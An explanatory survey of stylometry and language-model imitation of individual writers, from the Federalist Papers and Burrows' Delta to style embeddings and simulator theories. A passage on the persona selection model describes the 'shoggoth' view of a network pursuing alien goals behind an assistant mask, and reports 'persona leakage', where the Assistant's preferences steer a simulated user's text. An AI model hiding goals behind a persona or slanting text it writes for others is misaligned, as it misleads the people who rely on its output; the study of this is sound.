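# Do language models capture individual authors or only a blended voice?

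## How authorship is measured and how language models are trained

A language model is a program that learns to write by predicting text written by millions of people. It may capture their individual styles or only a blend of them. To find out which, researchers borrow from stylometry, which measures writing style by counting features such as common words, punctuation and sentence length. Scholars have used stylometry since the nineteenth century, mostly for authorship attribution, which means working out who wrote a text, with or without a list of candidates.

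### Common words and the Federalist Papers

In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the Federalist Papers, a series of anonymous newspaper essays meant to persuade New York to ratify the United States Constitution. Hamilton and Madison later left conflicting accounts of who had written what, and historians argued over twelve of the essays for a century and a half. The two men's prose was hard to tell apart. Both wrote long, oratorical sentences, averaging 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison.

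The statisticians Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, counted individual words instead, and gave a fuller account in a book the following year. Their best single marker was "upon", which Hamilton used about 3 times per 1,000 words and Madison about once per 6,000 words.

In essays of 2,000 words, Hamilton would use "upon" about six times per essay on average, and Madison about once every three essays. If each man uses the word at random at a constant average rate, it will be missing from about one in 400 of Hamilton's essays and seven in ten of Madison's. An essay without "upon" therefore favours Madison by nearly 300 to 1. Mosteller and Wallace thought such odds were too high because a writer's rates vary from one piece to the next, so they also used a formula that allows for this variation and gives less extreme odds. When they combined the evidence from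 30 words, all twelve essays were attributed to Madison. The evidence was weakest for No. 55, but it still favoured him by about 80 to 1 after every correction.

They had not expected the dullest words to provide the most evidence. Together, eight words (to, this, there, on, of, by, an, also) provided more than "upon" did. Linguists call these function words, such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions, which hold a sentence together and have little meaning of their own. They occur often enough for a count to be reliable, and Nerbonne (2007) notes in *The Exact Analysis of Text* that scholars still attribute their usefulness to the unconscious habits they reflect. Few writers keep track of how they use "by" and "to", though they are aware of choosing a word like "war".

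The Federalist attributions have mostly held up. Laramée's (2018) tutorial applies three other stylometric methods to the essays and mentions later studies in which Hamilton and Madison appear to have co-written more of them than previously thought.

### Burrows' Delta

Mosteller and Wallace compared two candidate authors and put a great deal of effort into choosing which words to count. In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows published Delta, a simpler method that works for any number of candidates and remains the standard tool for literary texts.

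The recipe starts from the most frequent words in a whole collection of texts, 150 of them in Burrows' own demonstration. For each word, the analyst works out how far a given text departs from the collection's average and expresses the result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. If "the" makes up 6% of the words in a typical text, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, then a text with 6.5% has a z-score of 1.0 for "the". Delta is the average gap between the z-scores of two texts, ignoring whether the gap is positive or negative:

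Delta(D, A) = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(D) − zᵢ(A)|

Here D is the disputed text, A is a candidate's known writing, and the sum runs over the n chosen words.

In an example with only three words, the disputed text has z-scores of 1.0, −0.5 and 0.2. Author A has 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5, so the gaps are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and Delta is 0.7 divided by 3, or 0.23. Author B has −0.6, 0.9 and −0.4, so the gaps are 1.6, 1.4 and 0.6, and Delta is 1.2. A has the lower Delta, so A is the more likely author by this measure.

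The z-scores keep very common words from outweighing the rest. In *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution*, Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2015) found that without z-scores, words below about the hundredth rank make almost no difference to the result. They also admit that nobody has a clear theory of why Delta works as well as it does. Burrows tested it on 32 long poems, half of them by poets outside the candidate set. Delta identified the right poet for 15 of the 16 poems by candidates and correctly placed 15 of the other 16 outside the set. Hoover's *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'* reports preliminary tests on American novels in which Delta got 19 of 20 right with the best choice of words, though on prose it was better at suggesting the right author than at ruling out the wrong ones.

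A Delta score means little in isolation. When Laramée ran the method on Federalist No. 64, which survives as a draft among John Jay's papers, Jay got the lowest score, at 1.535. The twelve disputed essays, treated as one more candidate, scored 1.537. The method got the right answer, but by a worryingly small margin.

### Style embeddings and the same-author threshold

A style embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, with texts by the same author lying close together. The network learns what to measure, whereas with Delta a person decides what to count. Several studies of imitation by language models use a network named LUAR, which Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*. It produces lists of 512 numbers. The researchers trained it on Reddit comments by a million people. At each step the network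 received two bundles of comments from each of 128 people, and training adjusted it so that the two bundles from one person moved closer together, relative to everyone else's. The trained network can also compare writing by people who were not in the training data.

Only the distances between lists are meaningful, and no single number in a list corresponds to a trait a reader could name, such as a fondness for semicolons. The usual measure is cosine distance, which is based on the angle between two lists when each is treated as an arrow. The distance is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

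Judging whether two texts are by the same person from the distance between them requires a threshold. Gupta and Ishihara set one in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) using Amazon product reviews of about 700 words each. They compared two reviews by each of 2,144 reviewers, and an equal number of pairs by different people. The average LUAR distance was 0.197 for same-author pairs and 0.371 for different-author pairs. The threshold that best separated the two groups, called the same-author threshold, was 0.2648. Two texts closer than this are classified as being by the same person.

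The two groups overlap slightly, and AUC (area under the curve) measures how well distance separates them. It is the chance that a randomly chosen same-author pair has a smaller distance than a randomly chosen different-author pair. Blind guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. LUAR scored 0.96 on the reviews, but a rough calculation from the spread of distances that Gupta and Ishihara report still puts about one pair in ten on the wrong side of the threshold. A single distance under 0.2648 is therefore some evidence of a shared author, but far from proof.

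Both figures also depend on the set-up. Gupta and Ishihara tried six embeddings on the same reviews, and the best threshold ranged from 0.12 for one to 0.40 for another, so a threshold is only useful with the embedding it was set for. Researchers also set thresholds by different rules. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), for example, uses the median of all the distances in the training data as the threshold for one version of LUAR. The length of the text matters at least as much. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026), LUAR had an AUC of 0.76 on blogs when given one post at a time and 0.96 when given five together. A baseline that compared weighted word counts had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than chance.

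Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026), in *STEB*, tested 40 embedding models on 96 sets of texts and found that the best model depended on the task. Embeddings built to capture meaning, the sort that search engines use, consistently did badly at style.

### Choosing among suspects, or judging one pair

Laramée used Delta for attribution, which means finding the most likely author among a given set of candidates. A threshold is for authorship verification, where the task is to decide whether one person wrote two texts. The difference matters a lot when a text is an imitation.

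Suppose a language model writes a story in the style of Hemingway. An embedding puts the story at a distance of 0.32 from Hemingway's own work and 0.45 from Virginia Woolf's, and the same-author threshold is 0.26. Attribution between the two novelists gives Hemingway, since his work is closer, but attribution from a closed list always produces a name, even when the true author is not on the list. Verification gives a negative result, because real pairs of texts by Hemingway are usually closer together than 0.32. Both results are correct. The model has moved toward Hemingway's style but has not matched it, and an experimenter who reports only the attribution result will make it sound as though it had.

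### Why topic misleads

People tend to write about the same subjects repeatedly, so a method that detects only topic may well correctly attribute two texts about fly-fishing to the same person without measuring anything about how that person writes. Mosteller and Wallace recognized this problem early and excluded words whose frequency depended on the subject. In the essays they studied, the rate of "war" ranged from zero to about 15 per 1,000 words, depending on whether the subject was armies or elections.

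Researchers can't remove words from a neural network by hand in the same way. Training rewards the network for telling people apart by any means, and topic is often the easiest. This reliance on topic shows when the network is tested on new material. Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues trained one version on Amazon reviews and tested whether it could find Reddit users' other comments in a large pool. The right user appeared in its top eight results 24% of the time, compared with 66% for the version trained on Reddit. The Reddit version's performance dropped much less when it was tested on Amazon reviews. The researchers suggest that because people on Reddit write about many subjects, topic is less useful for identifying them, and the network has to learn something else.

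Besides topic, networks trained to match texts by the same author appear to learn mostly style. In *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023) blanked out nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the training texts, so that a sentence like "The army marched upon the city" would become "The ___ ___ upon the ___". This removed nearly half of the words. Networks trained on what remained were in most cases only slightly worse at finding an author's other texts, and in a few cases better. Wang and colleagues still doubt that anyone can remove content completely and leave style intact. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) also acknowledges that its author models may have learned topic as a shortcut, and their accuracy falls on unfamiliar subjects.

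Experimenters can reduce this problem by choosing texts carefully. In the Amazon collection that Gupta and Ishihara used, no reviewer has two reviews in the same product category, so a same-author pair never consists of two reviews of headphones, for example. Experimenters can also mask the content words before comparing texts, as *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) does for all its methods except the neural ones.

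The problem is sharper for language models, because they are trained on so much text about who works on what. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) measured this with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 34 recent papers in computational linguistics. Given only five keywords, the model named one of a paper's authors 12% of the time. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and 76% with the full text. It is hard to say how much of the 23-point gain from abstract to full text comes from style, because a full paper also contains far more about its subject than an abstract does.

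Topic can also make an imitation seem closer to an author's style than it is. If a model imitating Hemingway writes about bullfights and trout streams, an embedding that is partly sensitive to subject will score the text as more similar to his because of those subjects.

### How language models learn

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, a procedure runs the model on over a trillion tokens of text and checks at each point how much probability the model gave to the true next token. It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the true token would have had a slightly higher probability. The model's error is called the loss, and it is the average negative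 natural logarithm of those probabilities, so a lower loss means better predictions. The loss at a single point is 0.69 if the model gives the true token a probability of one half, and 3.0 if it gives one twentieth.

Identifying the author of a text lowers a model's loss, even though nothing in this procedure is specifically about authors. For example, "upon" is more likely to appear after a page by Hamilton than after a page by Madison. On the single-voice account, a model writes in one averaged voice whomever it is asked to imitate. If it were trained on equal amounts of Hamilton and Madison, it would use "upon" about 1.6 times per 1,000 words when continuing either man's text, a rate that matches neither of them. On the simulator account, a pretrained model can write as any of many distinct people depending on its input. With the same training, it would use "upon" about 3 times per 1,000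 words after Hamilton and almost never after Madison.

Researchers call a model that has only been through pretraining a base model. It only continues text. It can write the second half of a letter from the first, but it may well follow a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Companies turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they show it examples of good answers and then reward the answers that graders prefer. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot is using a post-trained model.

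Post-training changes the same weights that hold whatever the model learned about individual writers. An assistant's imitation of a writer may be flat because pretraining never captured that writer, or because post-training gave the assistant a style of its own that is hard to suppress. Tests on assistants alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

There are also two ways to get a model to imitate an author. With in-context prompting, the experimenter puts instructions and samples of the author's writing into the input and leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on the author's works. (Post-training changes the weights too, but to make the model an assistant rather than to make it write like a particular person.) If prompting fails, the weights may still encode the author's style even though the prompt didn't elicit it. Successful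 fine-tuning reveals little about what pretraining had captured, because the new training may have supplied the style.

### Predicting, recognising and producing

"Capturing" a writer can mean at least three things, and experiments that sound alike often test different ones.

A model predicts an author's text well if it assigns high probability to the words the author wrote. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, train a separate small model on each of several novelists and compare the models' losses on a book that none of them has seen. One can also compare candidate authors by prompting. Hu, Zheng and Huang (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Authorship Attribution*, gave a model one sample by a known author, followed by an anonymous text introduced as the work of the same person, and added up the log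 probabilities of the anonymous text's tokens. They repeated this with a sample from each candidate. In one of their examples, a film review scores −958.41 after one reviewer's sample and −964.51 after another's. Because these are logarithms, the gap of 6.1 makes the first reviewer about 450 times as likely as the second if both were equally likely to begin with. With ten candidates and one sample from each, the method found the right author 85% of the time.

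This method differs from asking a model to recognise an author, where the model reads a text and has to name the writer or say which of several samples matches. Hu and colleagues compared their method with asking models directly, which was clearly less accurate. A model can fail to recognise an author even when its probabilities could be used to identify them, and it can succeed by relying on topic or general knowledge instead of style.

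Producing text is harder still, because the model has to build on its own sentences. When it predicts Hamilton's essay, every word it conditions on is Hamilton's, so a bad guess doesn't affect the next one. When it writes its own essay in Hamilton's manner, a slight lean towards another style reinforces itself, and by the third paragraph the model may be imitating its own second paragraph more than Hamilton. Researchers judge the result with the methods already described, comparing Delta scores or checking whether the text falls under a same-author threshold, and sometimes with an AI-text detector, a system trained to tell machine-written text from human text. A model could predict a writer very well and still fail all of these tests.

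## Two accounts of what a model learns from many writers

### Models as simulators

The simulator account began by asking what a perfect predictor of text would have to be able to do. It takes its name from *Simulators*, an essay that a researcher writing as janus published in September 2022 while at the AI company Conjecture. janus compares a model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 to the laws of physics. Those laws govern every movement of a student's pen during an exam, but a wrong answer is still the student's mistake. In the same way, janus argues, it is a mistake to credit the network with the opinions or manner of any one text it produces. On this account, the network is a simulator, meaning a rule for what comes next, and a voice belongs to one of the simulacra, the people and characters who appear when someone runs the rule.

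janus expected the rule to reach well beyond the writers in the training data. Almost every prompt is a string of words that has never occurred before, so a model that merely stored its examples would be useless. It has to learn how words combine in general. If it does this well enough, a user could get it to produce versions of anyone on record, and also of people who could have been on record but aren't. In janus's phrase it is "the behavior of a universe that is cloned". This matters for ordinary writers, because it means a model might imitate someone from a sample even if none of their work was in its training data. But the essay is about the limit of ever better prediction and has hardly any measurements in it. janus also concedes that a couple of pages of text leave most of the process that produced them undetermined.

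Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain the same idea with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot told to think of an object gives answers that fit its earlier ones, without settling on an object. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. They think of a role in the same way. At any point in a text, many characters could be speaking, some more probable than others, and each new sentence rules some of them out. They conclude that a base model has no "true authentic voice", which contradicts the single-voice account. They take no position on whether anything inside the network explicitly represents these characters.

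*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a model sometimes infers a partial, approximate representation of the beliefs and aims of whoever wrote the text so far, and that this representation affects what the model writes next. As evidence, the paper cites a model trained on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network could still predict whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the model wrote. In another experiment, models answered about 38% of a set of trick questions truthfully after a standard prompt, and 58% after a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith. After a prompt full of conspiracy theories, the figure fell below 20%.

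So models track something about who is writing. But a reviewer's mood and a professor's honesty are much less specific than a personal style, and neither experiment required a model to distinguish two people who write as similarly as Hamilton and Madison.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model*, by Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), gives the fullest recent statement of the simulator account. They credit the idea to others, including janus and Andreas. They use "persona" to mean any character that a model can simulate, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems.

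In the formal version of the persona selection model, a network learns a probability distribution over personas during pretraining. Post-training then updates this distribution, with each training example serving as evidence about one character, the Assistant. If the example is a patient answer to a rude question, versions of the Assistant that would have answered patiently become more probable and the others less. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation can shift the character further. On this account, one can predict what a chatbot will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

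Some odd results fit this account well. In one, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began answering unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for instance by giving the number of US states as 38. Someone who uses those names probably lived in the nineteenth century, so the training had shifted the model toward a whole kind of person.

But a network could represent many types of writer, such as the Victorian naturalist or the careless programmer, without representing any individual. The evidence for the persona selection model also mostly concerns traits and beliefs. It supports a coarse form of the simulator account and leaves open whether a model that matches the style of the right century would also match one naturalist's use of commas.

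Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant is a single coherent character, that the simulation is accurate, or that a model always stays in character. They are most unsure whether the Assistant accounts for everything a chatbot does. In one extreme view, the network is like an operating system that has no aims of its own and runs the Assistant as a program. In the opposite view, it is a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, which has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. In between, post-training might add a simple router that picks which persona to run. Marks and colleagues also don't know whether the theory will hold up as companies do more post-training.

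For imitation, it matters how far the Assistant affects text that isn't in its own voice, and Marks and colleagues report evidence both ways. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as a fragment of a code notebook, much as a base model might. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between a harmless task and a request for help with mass poisoning. The model completed the message with the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 such messages, its base model typically gave both results about even odds. One explanation they offer is "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits spread to other characters. If its preferences can affect what a simulated user writes, its habits of phrasing could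 also affect an imitation of Hemingway, though this experiment didn't measure style.

### Models as summaries of a population

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) set out a rival account in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*. They compare models to market prices, election results and measures such as gross domestic product. A price compresses what many buyers and sellers know and want into one number. It is useful because it leaves nearly everything out, and nobody can work backwards from it to a particular buyer. Farrell and colleagues call such summaries lossy and describe models as "lossy JPEGs" of their training data, after the image format that saves space by discarding fine detail. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang had popularized that comparison in a 2023 essay.

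They argue that models reproduce the probabilities of text faithfully "on average", and so tend to be most accurate where training data is plentiful and least accurate where it is scarce. This is a serious argument for the single-voice account. A novelist with one book of 100,000 words supplies roughly a ten-millionth of a training set of a trillion tokens. Learning how she uses semicolons would barely change the model's average loss, while learning what most novelists do would lower it on millions of pages. A network with limited capacity should therefore keep what writers share and drop what is peculiar to her. If it drops enough of what distinguishes individual writers, it will learn only a blended voice.

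Farrell and colleagues don't go that far. They worry about homogenisation, but they also suggest that models could help people draw on the diverse perspectives the models summarise. In their 2026 essay *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi write that someone using a chatbot is dealing with "an assemblage of people". They add that someone with the right access to a model and its training data can trace an output back to individual texts and their authors.

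A summary can keep a lot of structure, as a census does with its separate tables for every district. The two sides also agree on more than their vocabulary suggests, since janus too denies that the network is an agent with a point of view. On authorship, they disagree about how much detail about each writer survives training and whether the model uses it when it writes.

### Why averaged predictions need not yield averaged texts

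A model trained on many writers roughly predicts their average, but that doesn't mean it must write like their average.

Suppose that a model has learned each writer's habits perfectly but doesn't know who wrote the text in front of it. Its best prediction is then a mixture:

P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(author | text so far) × P(next word | author, text so far)

The sum runs over all possible authors. The first factor is how likely each author is, given the text so far, and the second is how likely that author would be to use the word next. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) use a similar formula for dialogue in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*. Their sum runs over states of a speaker, which include moods and goals as well as personality. They argue that a base model would approach the true mixture given enough representative text.

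Hamilton used "upon" 3 times per 1,000 words, and Madison used it once per 6,000. If they are the only possible authors and are equally likely, the model's first prediction is the average of their rates, about 1.6 per 1,000.

If an "upon" appears, Hamilton is 18 times as likely as Madison to have written it. The odds move from even to 18 to 1, which makes the probability of Hamilton just under 95%. The predicted rate for the following words rises to about 2.9 per 1,000, close to Hamilton's own. If the first 1,000 words instead contain no "upon", the odds are 17 to 1 for Madison, or 94%, because at a constant rate Hamilton would produce such a stretch about 5% of the time and Madison about 85%. The predicted rate then falls to about 0.3 per 1,000.

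The same thing happens when the model is writing. It picks a word at random according to its predictions, adds the word to the text, and predicts again from the longer text. An "upon" that comes up by chance makes further ones more likely, and a long stretch without one makes them rarer. Multiplying all these predictions together gives the probability of the complete text:

P(whole text) = ½ × P(whole text | Hamilton) + ½ × P(whole text | Madison)

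This is exactly the result of tossing a coin at the start and having one of the two men write the entire essay. The model's early predictions blend the two men's writing, but the blend disappears as the text gets longer.

In 2,000-word essays, a writer who used "upon" at the blended rate would leave it out of about 4% of essays, while the mixture would leave it out of 36%. The blended writer would use it exactly three times in 22% of essays, and the mixture would do so in 5%. Both average 3.2 uses per essay, so an experimenter who pooled a model's essays and reported only the average could not tell a single blended voice from two distinct ones.

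Andreas tested the idea with an artificial encyclopedia. Each article had one author, who belonged to one of three equally common types. The first type believed one set of statements, the second believed a different set, and the third believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without any information about who wrote what, and then had it generate new articles. Of the generated articles, 31% were consistent with the first type of author, 33% with the second, and 36% with only the third, which is close to the equal split in the training data. If the network had drawn from everyone's beliefs at once, nearly all its articles would have matched only the third type, provided the two sets had little in common.

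A simple classifier could also identify the author's type from the network's internal state, with 98% accuracy at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the initial state to the average state for the first type, 89% of the network's output consisted of that type's statements.

This shows that a network can learn separate authors from unlabelled text and then write as one of them at a time. It was an easy case, though, because there were only three types, with sharply different beliefs and thousands of articles each. Real training data comes from millions of people who mostly differ slightly, and many of them wrote only a few pages of it.

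### How a blend could still arise

The derivation assumes perfect knowledge of each writer, perfect inference and sampling directly from the predictions. Real systems can violate all three assumptions.

A model may fail to infer who is writing, but this produces a blend only if the model updates too little on the text. For example, if its odds between Hamilton and Madison stayed even however many times "upon" appeared, it would keep using the word 1.6 times per 1,000 words. Uncertainty alone wouldn't produce a blend, because a model that updates correctly ends up sounding like one writer, though perhaps the wrong one. Andreas gives a reason to expect trouble with this inference: learning a hidden variable from unlabelled data is hard, and training often settles on the wrong values. The inference is also much harder with a realistic number of writers. Picking out one writer from a million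 equally likely candidates takes about five independent clues, each as strong as a single "upon" is between Hamilton and Madison, and most features of style are weaker than that.

A prompt with few details causes a different problem that can look like the same one. Kang and colleagues point out that a short list of traits fits a vast number of people. Two runs from the same description may well produce two different people without the model making a mistake. If an experimenter asks for "a retired teacher from Ohio" with a particular woman in mind and gets someone unlike her, they have learned little about whether the model can imitate her.

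Limited capacity would damage the other factor in the formula, the knowledge of how each author writes. Suppose a network represents Hamilton and Madison only as "American political essayist of the 1780s". Even if it inferred this type with complete confidence, it would still use "upon" at an averaged rate. Its imitations would have the right period and genre, and much of the right vocabulary, but wouldn't match either man. This blend of a small group falls between an individual voice and the blend of everybody that the single-voice account describes.

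The way a system picks words also affects how well its output reflects a writer's habits. Many systems have a temperature setting, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice. At a temperature of 1, the system samples directly from the model's probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest words, and at zero the system always takes the likeliest one. Suppose one writer uses "upon" 40% of the time where either "on" or "upon" would fit, and another uses it 10% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, a perfect model of both would use "upon" 31% of the time for the first writer and 1% for the second. At zero it would never use "upon" for either, so this difference between them would disappear. For a third writer, who uses "upon" 60% of the time, it would always use it. Low temperatures can thus flatten some habits and exaggerate others without changing what the model has learned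 about the writers.

Finally, post-training may give a model a voice that persists whatever the prompt asks for.

### What each account predicts

If the simulator account is right, a good sample of someone's writing should bring a model most of the way to matching how that person writes. The model should predict the person's other texts better when given this sample than when given a stranger's, and its imitations of two people should differ about as much as the two people's own texts do. If the single-voice account is right, the sample should change little in the model's output besides the subject matter. Imitations of different writers should resemble one another more than they resemble their targets, and writers should no longer be recognizable once topic and fame don't identify them.

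A third possibility is that a model knows how individual authors write but still uses a default voice. In terms of the formula, the model's weights retain knowledge of how Hemingway writes, but the model gives most of the probability to the Assistant whatever the prompt contains. Kang and colleagues similarly describe post-training as making the speaker's personality largely independent of the context. The default voice may itself be a blend. According to one hypothesis in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas. If so, one network could contain both a blended voice and the individual voices it was drawn from.

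A model can have a default voice and still write in others. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), researchers assigned personas to AI agents and collected 145,090 of their posts and comments. A classifier choosing among 43 personas picked the right one 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance. This rules out a single voice in the strictest sense, at least for these models. But personas have different interests, so topic may explain much of the result. The result also doesn't show that any persona writes like a real person.

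The three possibilities predict different patterns across several kinds of test:

| Test | Simulator account | Single-voice account | Individuals known, default voice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming the writer of an unseen text | Often succeeds from style | Succeeds only through topic or fame | Often succeeds from style |
| Predicting a writer's text after a sample of their work | Much better than after a stranger's sample | Hardly better, once topic is held constant | Much better in a base model |
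| Comparing imitations of two writers | As far apart as the writers themselves | Close together | Close together from an assistant, further apart from its base model |
| Applying a same-author threshold to an imitation | Passes, given a long enough sample | Fails | Fails from an assistant, may pass from its base model |
| Fine-tuning on one writer | Adds little to a good prompt | Helps only with a lot of text | Helps a great deal with little text |

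## One model per author and the disputed fifteenth Oz book

The simplest way to test whether next-word prediction can pick up one person's style is to train a model on only that person's writing. Stropkay and colleagues trained separate small models, with the design of OpenAI's GPT-2, on Jane Austen, L. Frank Baum, Charles Dickens, F. Scott Fitzgerald, Herman Melville, Ruth Plumly Thompson, Mark Twain and H. G. Wells. Each model started from random weights, so everything it learned about English came from its author's books.

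The researchers held out one book per author for testing and trained on the others. They cut every author's training text to 643,041 tokens, which was all that remained of Fitzgerald once they had set aside his longest book. (Dickens's fourteen books run to almost seven times as much.) They stopped training when the loss fell to 3.0. Then they measured the loss of all eight models on each held-out book:

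Loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens in the test text, and P is the probability the model assigns to each token based on the ones before it. The author whose model has the lowest loss is the most likely writer.

Suppose a text has only three tokens. Baum's model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05, and Thompson's gives 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10. The average losses per token are 2.30 and 1.84, which favours Thompson. Over a whole book, a much smaller gap is enough to favour one author heavily. A difference of 0.01 per token over 50,000 tokens adds up to 500 in log probability, which gives odds with more than 200 digits. Those odds aren't believable, because each model only roughly approximates its author, but they show that a slight difference in style can be enough to identify one author over the other.

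The author's own model had the lowest loss in all ten repetitions of the experiment, which used different held-out books and training passages. That is 100% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

The losses also measure how alike two authors are. Stropkay and colleagues calculate how much worse each author's model does on the other's books than on its own author's, then average the two figures. Austen and Thompson were far apart by this measure, while Baum and Thompson were close together.

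### The Royal Book of Oz

It makes sense that Thompson's Oz books resemble Baum's, because his publisher hired her to continue the series with the same setting and many of the same characters. Baum wrote fourteen Oz books, beginning with *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, and died in 1919. The fifteenth, *The Royal Book of Oz*, came out in 1921 with Baum's name on the cover. It credited Thompson only with having "enlarged and edited" the work, and Baum's widow said in a letter at the front that it drew on her husband's unfinished notes. *Who Wrote the 15th Book of Oz?* (Binongo, 2003) suggests that the publisher invented the notes to ease the change of author and protect sales.

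Binongo counted the 50 most common function words in blocks of 5,000 words from both writers' Oz books. He then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the texts varied most, and it separated the two authors cleanly. Thompson used words such as "up", "down", "over" and "back" about twice as often as Baum, who preferred "which", "that", "but" and "not". *The Royal Book* fell on Thompson's side, while the fourteenth book, edited by one of Baum's sons and published after Baum's death, fell on Baum's side.

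Stropkay and colleagues reached the same answer by training one language model on each author's undisputed Oz books. Thompson's model had the lower loss on the fifteenth book. Each author's model also had the lower loss on a book by that author that wasn't about Oz, so the models differ in more than how each author describes Oz. Neither method can show whether Baum left notes, since Thompson could have used his plot and written every sentence herself.

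A test with only two candidate authors can point to one of them even when neither wrote the text. In 1998 Martin Gardner, a popular writer on mathematics and an expert on Baum, published *Visitors from Oz*, in which he tried to approximate Baum's simple style. Binongo's analysis placed the book on Thompson's side, although she had died 22 years earlier. Binongo could separate Gardner from both authors only after doubling the size of the blocks and looking at a second direction. The attribution of *The Royal Book* is safer because that dispute is only between Baum and Thompson. Gardner's attempt is also a useful standard for machines, because a devoted human imitator who knew the originals very well did not reproduce Baum's use of common words.

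### What the models pick up

To find out which features the models relied on, Stropkay and colleagues trained new ones on altered books. One version replaced every function word with the same marker, another did this to every content word, and a third replaced each word with its part of speech. Content words alone were enough to pick out six of the eight authors, function words five (including both Oz writers), and parts of speech only three. All three versions worked less well than the full text.

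These counts come from a weaker test than the 100% figure does. The weaker test compares one model's loss on its own author's book with its loss on other authors' books, and a book in plain, repetitive prose may have a low loss under any author's model.

Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2025), in *Attributing authorship via the perplexity of authorial language models*, make a stronger claim for content words. For each candidate author, they trained a copy of pretrained GPT-2 further on that author's writing. They compared the copies by perplexity, which is e raised to the loss and so ranks them in the same order as the loss. The method chose correctly among 50 bloggers 84% of the time and among 62 film reviewers 99.5%. When they scored texts on one class of word at a time, nouns did better than any class of function word.

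That seems to contradict Mosteller and Wallace, who excluded words like "war" because they depend on the subject. Huang and colleagues reply that a model judges each word in its context, whereas a count combines all its uses. Almost every writer follows "refuses" with "to", so the "to" reveals almost nothing about the author. A noun has many more plausible alternatives, so the writer's choice reveals more. In one blog post about a new fast-food restaurant, most of the evidence identifying the author came from the word "towns", which the author had used to poke fun at the locals by comparing them with people elsewhere.

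The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Across word classes, accuracy correlated with how common the class was, at above 0.95 on all four collections. Huang and colleagues point out that they average over the number of words, so nouns don't score higher just because there are more of them. But an average over many words is less noisy than an average over few, which would favour common classes even if each noun revealed no more about the author than each preposition.

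Averaged over the four collections, their accuracy was 88%, but older methods came close. A classifier that counts short sequences scored 87%, and a compression method with no pretraining scored 81%. Much of what a predictor uses to identify a writer may therefore be quite shallow, such as favourite phrases and punctuation habits.

### One sample and a pretrained model

A model trained on one author has nobody else's style to blend in. The harder case for the simulator account is a single network trained on millions of people, which has to adjust to whichever writer it is given. The method of Hu and colleagues, which compares how probable an anonymous text is after a sample by each candidate, tests this. If all candidates are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule turns the results into a probability for each one:

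P(author a | text) = P(text | sample by a) / Σ P(text | sample by b)

The sum runs over all candidates b. This is the mixture formula in reverse, and it assumes that one sample is enough to identify its writer. If it isn't, the model's predictions remain partly a mixture of several writers, and the candidates' scores move closer together.

With 50 film reviewers to choose from and one review by each, the method was right 76% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. In a test with ten candidates, adding a sentence between the two texts to state that the same author had written both raised accuracy from 70% to 85%.

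Larger models did somewhat better. On film reviews with ten candidates, base models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights scored 80%, 84% and 88%. Each figure comes from only 100 trials, though, and with the newer LLaMA-3 the larger model was slightly worse on blogs. Post-training had a more consistent effect. The base model was more accurate than its chat version in all eight comparisons, by 3 to 16 points.

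The chat versions also gave much less accurate answers than their probabilities would have allowed. When Hu and colleagues tested LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct in 2024, its probabilities identified the right reviewer 79% of the time, but it named the right one only 31% of the time when asked. *Frontier models need only one text* found that the best recent models can name many authors without a list of candidates.

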